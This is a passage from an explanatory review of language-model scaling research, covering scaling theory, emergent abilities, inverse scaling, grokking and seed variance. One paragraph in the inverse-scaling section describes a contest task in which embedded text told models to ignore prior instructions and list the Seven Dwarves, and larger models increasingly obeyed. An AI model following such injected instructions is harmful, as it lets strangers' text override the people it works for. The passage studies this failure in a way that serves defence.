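The simplest text has no long-range correlations for a model to learn, yet it gave about the same exponent as real text, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. However, the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, because Barkeshli and colleagues kept model size fixed along each curve and fitted a separate loss floor to each, while Cagnetta and colleagues made sure that model size did not limit the loss. Testing whether γ/(2β) still predicts the exponent would require training models on the simplified texts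 using Cagnetta and colleagues' procedure.

### A theory that developers already use

Theory has been more useful for choosing hyperparameters. A short calculation shows why wider networks usually need a lower learning rate. A unit in a layer of width m adds up m products of weights and inputs. At the start of training the weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√m, so positive and negative products largely cancel and the sum is around 1. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way. Common optimizers change each weight by roughly the learning rate η, in whichever direction lowers the loss, so the changes tend to add up instead of cancelling. One step can therefore change the sum by about

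η × m.

With a width of 384 and a learning rate of 0.001, the change is about 0.4, which is sizeable but manageable. With a width of 3,840, it is about 4, which swamps the original sum. Dividing the learning rate for these layers by ten keeps the effect of a step the same.

Maximal update parameterization is a set of rules for choosing the learning rates and starting weights of every layer. It grew out of the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. Researchers first studied such networks in a form where the individual weights and internal representations hardly change during training, although many tiny changes together still alter the output. Theorists can solve these networks almost completely and predict their errors on new data, but the networks do not learn new features. If the final layer's weights start much smaller, the other layers have to change more, and the network learns features.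 As Simon and colleagues explain, Yang and Hu showed that every such set of rules leads to one of these two outcomes if training neither blows up nor stalls. Maximal update parameterization leads to feature learning.

In practice, developers can tune a narrow network with little compute and use nearly the same settings, adjusted by the rules, for a wide one. Yang and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on WikiText-2. Under the usual rules, the best learning rate fell as width increased, while under the new ones it stayed almost constant. This removes one reason a larger network can look worse than it is.

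However, the theory does not fully explain why the method works. Its proofs concern infinite width, while the width of a real network is far smaller than the size of its dataset. The method requires the best settings to stop changing much once networks reach a modest width, and researchers have only begun to explain why this happens. The rules for depth are less certain than those for width, since theorists know two ways to scale down each layer's contribution as layers are added, which produce different trained networks.

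Preliminary results from Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that networks set up this way need fewer parameters to reach the same loss. If so, the best number of training tokens per parameter would change with the compute budget, contrary to the Chinchilla rule of thumb. Even then, developers could use the theory itself only to decide how to train a larger network, not to predict its loss.

### The case for a "mechanics" of learning

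Simon and colleagues think such partial successes are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how a network's parameters change during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move. It would predict averages over many parameters and examples rather than individual ones. Besides maximal update parameterization and the scaling laws, they cite simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly and regularities that recur across very different systems. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

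One of their best examples concerns the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like ½λx², where λ is the curvature and x the distance from the minimum. A training step changes x to

(1 − ηλ)x.

If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands further from the minimum than it started. In experiments that trained three architectures on the whole training set at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists have since explained why it stops rising. Overshooting makes the parameters oscillate, and the oscillations push them towards flatter regions. Theorists still have no good explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks, but the learning rate is enough to predict roughly where it will settle.

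Scaling exponents are much further from this standard. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. They consider the work of Cagnetta and colleagues progress, but not yet a framework that holds across realistic settings. They list the problem among ten that they expect theorists to solve within a decade.

They also reply to several objections, but they state these objections themselves, and a determined skeptic might argue them more forcefully. One is that competent people have worked on a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks are recent, that researchers can now test ideas quickly by experiment, and that other sciences took decades too. These are reasons to keep trying, but they aren't evidence that a theory is near.

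Another objection is that the systems that theorists understand are far too simple to explain much about a large language model. Simon and colleagues accept that a complete account will take a long time, but argue that theories of small parts are useful meanwhile. Maximal update parameterization supports their argument. A third objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both. The evidence on exponents supports them, since changing the images changed the exponents in one set of experiments, while the random sequences gave power laws that the data alone do not explain.

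They respond to the suggestion that AI systems will work out the theory first by arguing that progress will more likely come from people working with AI, and that human oversight of these systems requires a theory people can follow. Whether their forecast about progress is right depends on how fast AI research tools improve. Their point about oversight would hold even if an AI system found the theory.

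For a developer whose model has failed a test, the most important objection is that a theory of parameters and gradients is too fine-grained to show what a model can do, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare the levels at which networks can be studied to physics, biology and psychology, and place a model's capabilities at the psychology level, the furthest from learning mechanics. They hope that research into the internal mechanisms of trained networks will connect that level to learning mechanics. Until it does, a developer could not use even an exact derivation of every exponent to predict whether a larger language model will be able to add numbers.

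## Task scores: sudden gains, irregular trends and the dispute over measurement

A language model's score on a task can stay flat while its loss falls, and then rise steeply. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether such rises are real or come from the scoring method.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." Scores stay near chance until models reach some critical scale, then rise well above chance. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the trend from smaller models.

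One of their dozens of examples was a test of arithmetic with short numbers, such as three-digit addition. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. LaMDA, a Google language model, made the same jump at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, another example, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing among the four options. GPT-3 beat chance at 175 billion parameters, Gopher at 280 billion and Chinchilla at 70 billion.

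These models are now old, and the figures don't establish how large a model must be to do a task. Even at the time, the figures differed between models by a factor of four or five, and Wei and colleagues warned that better training data could lower them.

The definition covers only which models have an ability. Most of the dispute is about the further claims that the gain was sudden and that nobody could have predicted it.

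### How steady progress can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that a model can improve steadily while its score jumps. Their argument starts from the premise that the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. For illustration they use a power law,

loss = (c/N)^a,

with positive constants c and a, although any smooth decline would do. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

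p = e^(−loss),

and p rises smoothly towards 1. They then assume that the test counts an answer as right only if all k of its tokens are right, and that the model's errors on different tokens are independent. The probability of a correct answer is then

accuracy = p^k.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following results.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
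|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy per token rises by 19 percentage points and the share of correct answers by about 80. Someone who counted wrong tokens would see steady progress.

When answers are longer, the rise in accuracy also occurs at larger model sizes. If the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, reaching a given accuracy on ten-token answers takes 100 times as many parameters as reaching it on one-token answers.

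Small tests make gains look more sudden. A model that gets half its tokens right will produce about one correct ten-token answer in a thousand, so it will probably score zero on a 200-question test and look incapable. Gaps between model sizes also make gains look more sudden. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a gradual rise between those sizes would look like a single step.

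Multiple-choice tests usually give full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. Suppose a wrong option stays at a probability of 0.47. If the right option rises from 0.20 to 0.46, the score is still zero, but a further rise to 0.48 brings full credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but their premise about smoothness matters more. Scaling laws show that the average loss over a large body of text declines smoothly, but the argument depends on a smooth decline in loss on the few tokens that make up test answers. A model could suddenly learn addition with little change in its average loss. Michaud and colleagues propose that many such sudden gains add up to a smooth curve. Testing the premise therefore requires measurements on the tasks themselves.

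### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues made such measurements for arithmetic. They gave four models of the GPT-3 family problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two solved examples in the prompt. When they counted only whole answers, performance on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. A larger test set showed that even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^k predicts. The premise about smoothness therefore seems sound for these two tasks, although the evidence comes from only four models.

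The next test used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Signs of emergence appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Jason Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score. That percentage is hard to interpret alone, because if nearly all the tasks used those two metrics, nearly all the jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so jumps could have appeared under the others.

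The count of 5 metrics also depends on the formula used to detect jumps, which divides a model family's total gain by the typical change in score between neighbouring sizes. A family scoring 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 40% gets about 390, while one scoring 2, 6, 15 and 85% gets about 9, although its last step is larger.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" was able to rescore LaMDA's answers because the model's outputs were public. It took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under the multiple-choice score and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Under the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

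Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose that way.

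Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported emergent abilities of language models appear to be mirages, but they do not rule out that models can have such abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying the mirage exists only "because of the programmers' choice of metric." The evidence supports the paper's more cautious claim.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

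Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not changed. But they considered the metric an incomplete explanation at best, partly because many of the jumps were on tasks where the model only picks an option, so there is no long answer to give partial credit for. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection with their point about multiple-choice marking.

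For a user, the strict metric is often the right one. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong place or nowhere. In the table, a model with 90% accuracy per token fails on about two answers in three, and a model with 99% fails on one in ten. The 99% model may be worth using and the 90% model is not, even if the network changed gradually in between. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues object to calling an ability unpredictable when it could have been predicted from another metric, not to the use of strict metrics.

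But a curve that looks smooth once all the models exist was not necessarily predictable beforehand. To forecast the share of correct answers, a developer has to forecast the accuracy per token at a model size nobody has trained, and p^k magnifies any error. If she expects 0.97 and gets 0.95, ten-token answers will be right 60% of the time instead of the 74% she forecast. Schaeffer, Koyejo and others address this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), where they accept that forecasts of particular abilities have been much less successful than forecasts of the loss.

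A smoother metric is therefore useful mainly as an early sign of progress. A developer whose small model gets no sums right can check whether the edit distance between the model's answers and the correct ones falls as she tries larger models. If it does, she has some reason to continue, but she can't yet predict when whole answers will be right.

### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reported jumps in task scores that remained when the metric changed. They trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared scores on 12 tasks with each model's training loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

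Scores on eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four tasks were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of math word problems). Scores on these four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

To test the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues marked MMLU and C-Eval again with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. With four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each one 25% scores

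0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model that always gives 70% to the first option and 10% to each of the other three, whatever the question, has an average Brier score of 1.02. It can improve this to 0.75 without learning anything about the answers, just by giving each option 25%. The models scored no better than 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold.

A similar effect might explain part of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores. Anyone who uses a continuous metric needs to know what a model with no ability would score on it.

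Du and colleagues' result is strong evidence that the scoring method does not create every threshold. But they applied continuous metrics only to the two sets of exam questions, not to the word problems, where a single wrong step can make the final answer wrong. Past the threshold, the scores rose gradually, so the models did not acquire the ability all at once. Still, a developer who extrapolated from the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the rise.

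The finding also changes what a failed test suggests. Du and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with only 13 billion parameters, thanks to more and better training data. If an ability depends on reaching a certain loss, more data can produce it without a larger network. Sometimes a larger network cannot produce it at all. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, training on D tokens keeps the loss above F = E + B/D^b at any size. To get the loss below a threshold T, a network needs

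N > (A / (T − F))^(1/a).

If T is below F, no number of parameters is enough. Developers could use the formula to make forecasts if they knew T in advance, but so far they have found T only by training a model that crosses it. The value of 2.2 also does not apply to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and how the software divides it into tokens.

Researchers still disagree about these sudden gains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the abilities as appearing abruptly, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in internal measurements of small networks. Chance may also explain some published jumps. Each point on these graphs usually represents a single trained model, and training with another random seed might have moved it. BIG-Bench's roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics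 and 10 model families also make about 88,000 combinations, which gives many opportunities for a jump to appear by chance.

### How often scores follow a regular trend

The examples in this dispute were chosen because something odd happened. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at a broader set, 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. In the best case, a task score y is related to x, a measure of how badly the model predicts a validation text, by a formula such as

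y = a · e^(cx) + b,

with three fitted constants. A developer can extend such a curve to larger models.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) closely followed a trend of this kind. The other 28 fell into five groups. In inverse scaling, the score gets worse as the model predicts the text better, and in nonmonotonic scaling it changes direction. Scores on noisy tasks improve, but with too much scatter for a useful forecast. Trendless tasks show no clear relationship. In breakthrough scaling, the score stays low and then climbs steeply, as in the examples from Wei and colleagues.

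The 39% describes one set of tasks and models, not language models in general. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for every model tested, in which case larger models would show one. On the other hand, a task counted as predictable if a curve fitted existing results, which is easier than forecasting the results of an untrained model.

The trends also depended on choices that might seem harmless, such as the validation text. Comparing the losses of models trained on different text requires measuring them on the same validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture that also contains code. They plotted the models' scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against their validation loss. RedPajama looked like the better training text when they measured the loss on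 C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on a collection of programs in 100 languages. The CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. Only the models' positions on the loss axis changed, because training on code makes a model better at predicting code.

HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene. On this test, the two training texts gave the same curve when the validation text was C4, but C4 appeared to be a much better training text when the validation text was the programs.

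The format of a test can matter as much. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and a second research group, and found visibly different trends in three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first study but improved along a clean curve in the second. The first study used fewer answer choices, though the models and other details also differed. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores improved in both studies, but along curves of different shapes.

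Developers therefore have to use their own models, training data and test format to check whether a task is predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods may eventually make the trends more reliable, much as better techniques made networks easier to train.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Inverse scaling, in which larger networks fail more often at a task, is the most direct challenge to the practice of training a larger network after a failure. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. Contestants developed their tasks on GPT-3 models. The organizers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win just by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also had people answer a sample of the questions, and for every winning task these answers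 matched the official ones at least 98% of the time.

The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won a third prize. None won a first or second prize, because no task showed clearly enough that the failure would have serious consequences in practice. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four suspected causes of failure.

| Suspected cause | Example | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
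| Memorized text outweighs the instructions | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | Write "fonder" |
| Training text contains human errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Answer no |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Is a beagle "not a type of" dog or pigeon? | Choose dog |
| Solved examples suggest the wrong rule | Judge a bet, after examples in which every good bet won and every bad one lost | Judge the bet by its result |

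In the first two rows, the larger model fails because it has learned its training text better. The training objective rewards a model for predicting "fonder" after that phrase and fallacies where people commit them, so the same learning can lower the loss and make the answers worse.

The beagle question shows how a gain in ability can lower a score. Small models can't handle the question format and choose more or less at random, so they get about half of such questions right. Somewhat larger models know that a beagle is a dog but miss the "not", so they choose the wrong answer more often.

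The example about John's pet is weaker evidence. The correct answer to every question in that set was "Yes", so a model with a slight preference for "No" would fail them all. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the lack of "No" answers is why accuracy was typically close to either 100% or zero.

A contest that pays people to find tasks on which performance worsens with scale can't show how common such tasks are. The 46 tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined are more informative on this question because nobody had chosen them for this reason, and performance still worsened with scale on some of them.

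### When the trend reversed

The bets in the table come from a task called Hindsight Neglect. One question describes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, an average loss of $46.70. The player takes the bet and happens to win. The correct answer is that he made a bad decision, but in all ten solved examples the outcome had matched the quality of the decision. Accuracy fell with model size across three versions of GPT-3, and fell again with GPT-3.5. Continuing that trend would have meant an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored 100%.

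Model size may not fully explain the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues were not sure whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as the earlier models, or whether the version tested had received extra training on human feedback.

Google's PaLM models allowed a cleaner comparison because they shared a design. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all 11 winning tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on the other four.

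Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task instead, and the largest ignore it. This explanation fits the beagle question well, but the researchers call it speculative and did not test it. They also stress that a task is not solved just because scores on it rise. On several of the six tasks, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest, and on the beagle task even the best model was near chance.

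Changing the prompt often improved scores more than changing the model's size. With one solved example added, scores on the four remaining tasks no longer kept falling as models grew. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size, even the one with 1 billion parameters, answered questions like the one about John's pet almost perfectly. A developer who responded to the original failure only by scaling up would have trained a model with 540 billion parameters and still got a poor score.

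Scores can also rise with scale and then fall. In another winning task, the model was instructed to capitalize some sentences and not to obey any instructions in them. The last sentence was an instruction to ignore what came before and list the Seven Dwarves. Models improved up to about 10^21 FLOP of training compute, as they learned to copy text in the required form. Beyond that, every model series got worse, apparently because the models had become better at following instructions. Such attacks, known as prompt injection, are a security problem for any system that reads text from strangers. McKenzie and colleagues thought this failure was especially likely to keep growing unless developers train models to distinguish instructions from other text.

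### Failures that larger models did not repair

GPT-4 still tended to reproduce the memorized phrases. Its accuracy on that task was below chance and lower than every GPT-3 model's. Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help either. On a related task, which required repeating a sentence without correcting its mistakes, performance declined more steeply with size in two series of models that had received this training.

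Memorization grows with scale. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model ten times larger could reproduce about 19% more of its training data from memory, which is a problem if the data include personal information. They also cite tests of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Larger versions wrote more correct code overall, which is all an average score would show, but the gap between their results on clean code and on code with subtle bugs widened.

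*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) provides more recent evidence of a lasting failure. Marín tested two older families of open models, OPT and Pythia, on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. As the OPT models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, their accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%, while their loss on the questions fell by 31%. On arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31% over the same range.

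Marín interprets the flat line as a ceiling on what these models can learn about such questions, and suggests that they became more confident in wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned only the answer format. If the loss refers to the letter of the correct option, a model that splits its probability equally among A, B, C and D has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. The measured loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1, still above that level, so learning the format could explain the whole improvement. The models may also have been below a threshold of the kind Du and colleagues describe. Chinchilla, which has the same general design, scored far above chance on MMLU as a whole.

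Marín says his experiments, which he ran in January 2024, do not settle whether the limit comes from the design or from how developers trained these particular models. To find out whether current models have such ceilings, researchers would need a family of models that differ only in size, unlike those in Bie and colleagues' addition tests.

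## Small-model experiments: what changes when a network starts to solve a task

Researchers can afford to train families of models that differ only in size when the models are small. A transformer that adds long numbers may need only a few hours of training on one graphics processor, so researchers can train hundreds of copies with different random seeds, whereas developers usually train a frontier model once. Researchers can also choose a task whose solution they already know and check whether the network has learned it. They can then change something inside the network and see whether its answers change.

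### Learning the rule long after memorizing the examples

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Their main example was division on a clock with 97 hours. Each number had its own arbitrary symbol, so the network could not use digits and had to learn how the numbers were related from the examples alone.

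The network trained on half of all possible divisions. It got nearly all of these training examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps, but it had only memorized them. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about 100,000 steps, then rose and was almost perfect after about a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization "grokking". A developer who stopped training at 50,000 steps would have seen the network fail on the other half, and might have concluded that it was the wrong size.

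The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When networks learning to combine permutations trained on 25% to 30% of the possible examples, removing another 1% lengthened the median training time by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. The networks never solved one formula, x³ + xy² + y, within 100,000 steps, with any amount of training data up to 95% of the table.

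The delay also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attribute it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights.

### Measures that improve before the test score

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the possible pairs. The trained network turns each number into a rotation. It combines the rotations for a and b, then gives each candidate answer c a score of

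cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A single value of k does not separate the candidates well. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost one full turn. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, or frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4. Deleting any one of these frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except these five lowered the loss by 70%.

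Nanda and colleagues then applied two new measures to the whole training run. One is the loss when the network's output keeps only the five frequencies, which shows how well the rotation method works by itself. The other is the loss on the training examples when the output lacks those frequencies, which shows how well the network can do by memorizing. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training data.

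| Epochs | Ordinary training loss | Ordinary test loss | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs in the middle row, the ordinary curves showed no sign of progress, but the network was gradually replacing its memorized answers with rotations. The test score jumped only when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution, after the network had already learned the rule. Weight decay or something similar was necessary in these experiments, though the million-step example from Power and colleagues had none.

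These measures explain the jump, but they could not have been used to forecast it, because Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies in the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen. Other measures can be computed during training. The total size of the weights often falls as a network generalizes, but *ILDR* (2026) notes that this usually happens at or after the transition. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a measure of the loss's curvature that began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalized on modular arithmetic. Blocking the related part of the gradient prevented grokking, but boosting the curvature did not make it happen sooner.

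Theory has made progress on the simplest cases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how two-layer networks learn these frequencies from random starting weights. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simplified setting in which the starting weights, the strength of the signal, regularization and the amount of data jointly determine whether and when grokking occurs.

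Size affects the delay in an unexpected way. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many widths on modular division, with ten seeds for each. The smallest failed. Somewhat larger ones generalized without any delay, even when they had room to memorize the whole training set, and still larger ones memorized first and generalized later. Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how long each network takes to memorize random answers and found that the number of epochs is roughly

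12 × e^(11.1f),

where f is the share of the network's memory that the answers would fill. If the answers would fill half of it, memorizing takes about 3,100 epochs, and if they would fill a tenth, about 37. The time needed to find the rule falls less steeply with size, so beyond some size memorization wins. The crossing point tracked the size at which delays became consistent, though with a systematic offset.

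### The same size, a different random seed

Networks of the same size, trained on the same data with the same settings, can end up with very different abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 transformers at each of more than a dozen sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The answers were written in reverse order, as in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, and the data included markers showing which digits belong together. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, failures and high scores, with little in between.

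As the networks grew, the share of runs that succeeded rose fairly gradually, while the most common score jumped. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful run always scores 90% and a failed one scores zero. The most common score then jumps from zero to 90% when the share of successful runs passes half, even if that share rises gradually.

| Invented network | Successful runs out of 100 | Average score | Most common score |
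|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 9% | 0% |
| Medium | 40 | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 70 | 63% | 90% |
| Very large | 95 | 86% | 90% |

No medium network scores near the 36% average, so the average doesn't mean that medium networks can do about a third of the task. A developer who trains one network of each size will most likely get scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears between medium and large. There is also a 12% chance that her medium network succeeds and her large one fails, which would look like inverse scaling.

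In this example, retraining with a different seed can be a better response to failure than scaling up. Suppose a large run costs as much as four medium ones. Four medium runs with different seeds have an 87% chance of at least one success, compared with 70% for the large run. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a frontier model. A developer who can afford only one run cannot tell whether a failure was due to an unlucky seed.

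Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size, since no network with one or two layers could add the longer numbers. A cluster of highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trains only one network at each size may therefore place the threshold far too high. The runs still fell into two clusters when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the strictness of the accuracy measure does not explain the split.

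In another task, the networks counted from one number to another. As four-layer networks became wider, their average accuracy fell and then rose, a U-shaped trend like those Wei, Kim and colleagues found in PaLM. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving throughout.

Larger networks can also differ more from one another in how they solve a task. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while the wrong one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The test used sentences for which the rules give different results, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Networks with three layers scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored zero, because each applied one of the rules consistently.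 A test using sentences like the training examples could not have distinguished these networks.

Training large language models hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero and others 25% or more, while copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above 25%. Guessing gives a score of 25%, and the copies near zero had failed to produce a valid choice, so the experiment mainly measures whether the models learned the answer format.

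Random seeds matter much less for average scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of open language models, to give ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Limited compute ruled out larger sizes. On the four benchmarks where every size beat chance, only two runs stood out from others of their size, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training.

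Models with similar average scores still gave different answers. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds was about halfway between chance and perfect, which with four equally likely options means choosing the same answer about 62% of the time. A benchmark score can therefore be stable across seeds even when the models differ widely in which questions they get right.

### Copying an ability into an earlier checkpoint

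At each position, a transformer's attention heads weight the tokens so far and combine information from them according to those weights. A head's weights are its attention pattern. During training, the heads learn which tokens to weight most in which contexts.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the ten seeds of each Pythia model to find out what changes when an ability appears. In their main task, the prompt contains a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the time varied widely between seeds.

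Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. At the same time, one attention head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy, and the model needed both heads.

A change in attention that coincides with a new ability might be a side effect, so Baherwani and colleagues tested whether it caused the ability. They gave the prompt to the first checkpoint that answered correctly and recorded the attention pattern of every head. Then they gave the same prompt to the previous checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern at a time with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. When they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads that raised it most, all together, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability without any change to its weights.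 It must already have had most of the other components it needed.

Three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list, gave similar results. This is good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck, but each main test used a single prompt, and the 16 heads were the ones that helped most on that prompt. With other prompts for the repetition task, the ability appeared at different times. In the largest model, the sets of heads that helped on different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. Different prompts evidently share some, but not all, of the mechanism for repeating a string.

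Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that has one. The network sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of the same three input bits every time, but the network isn't told which three. The parity is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1.

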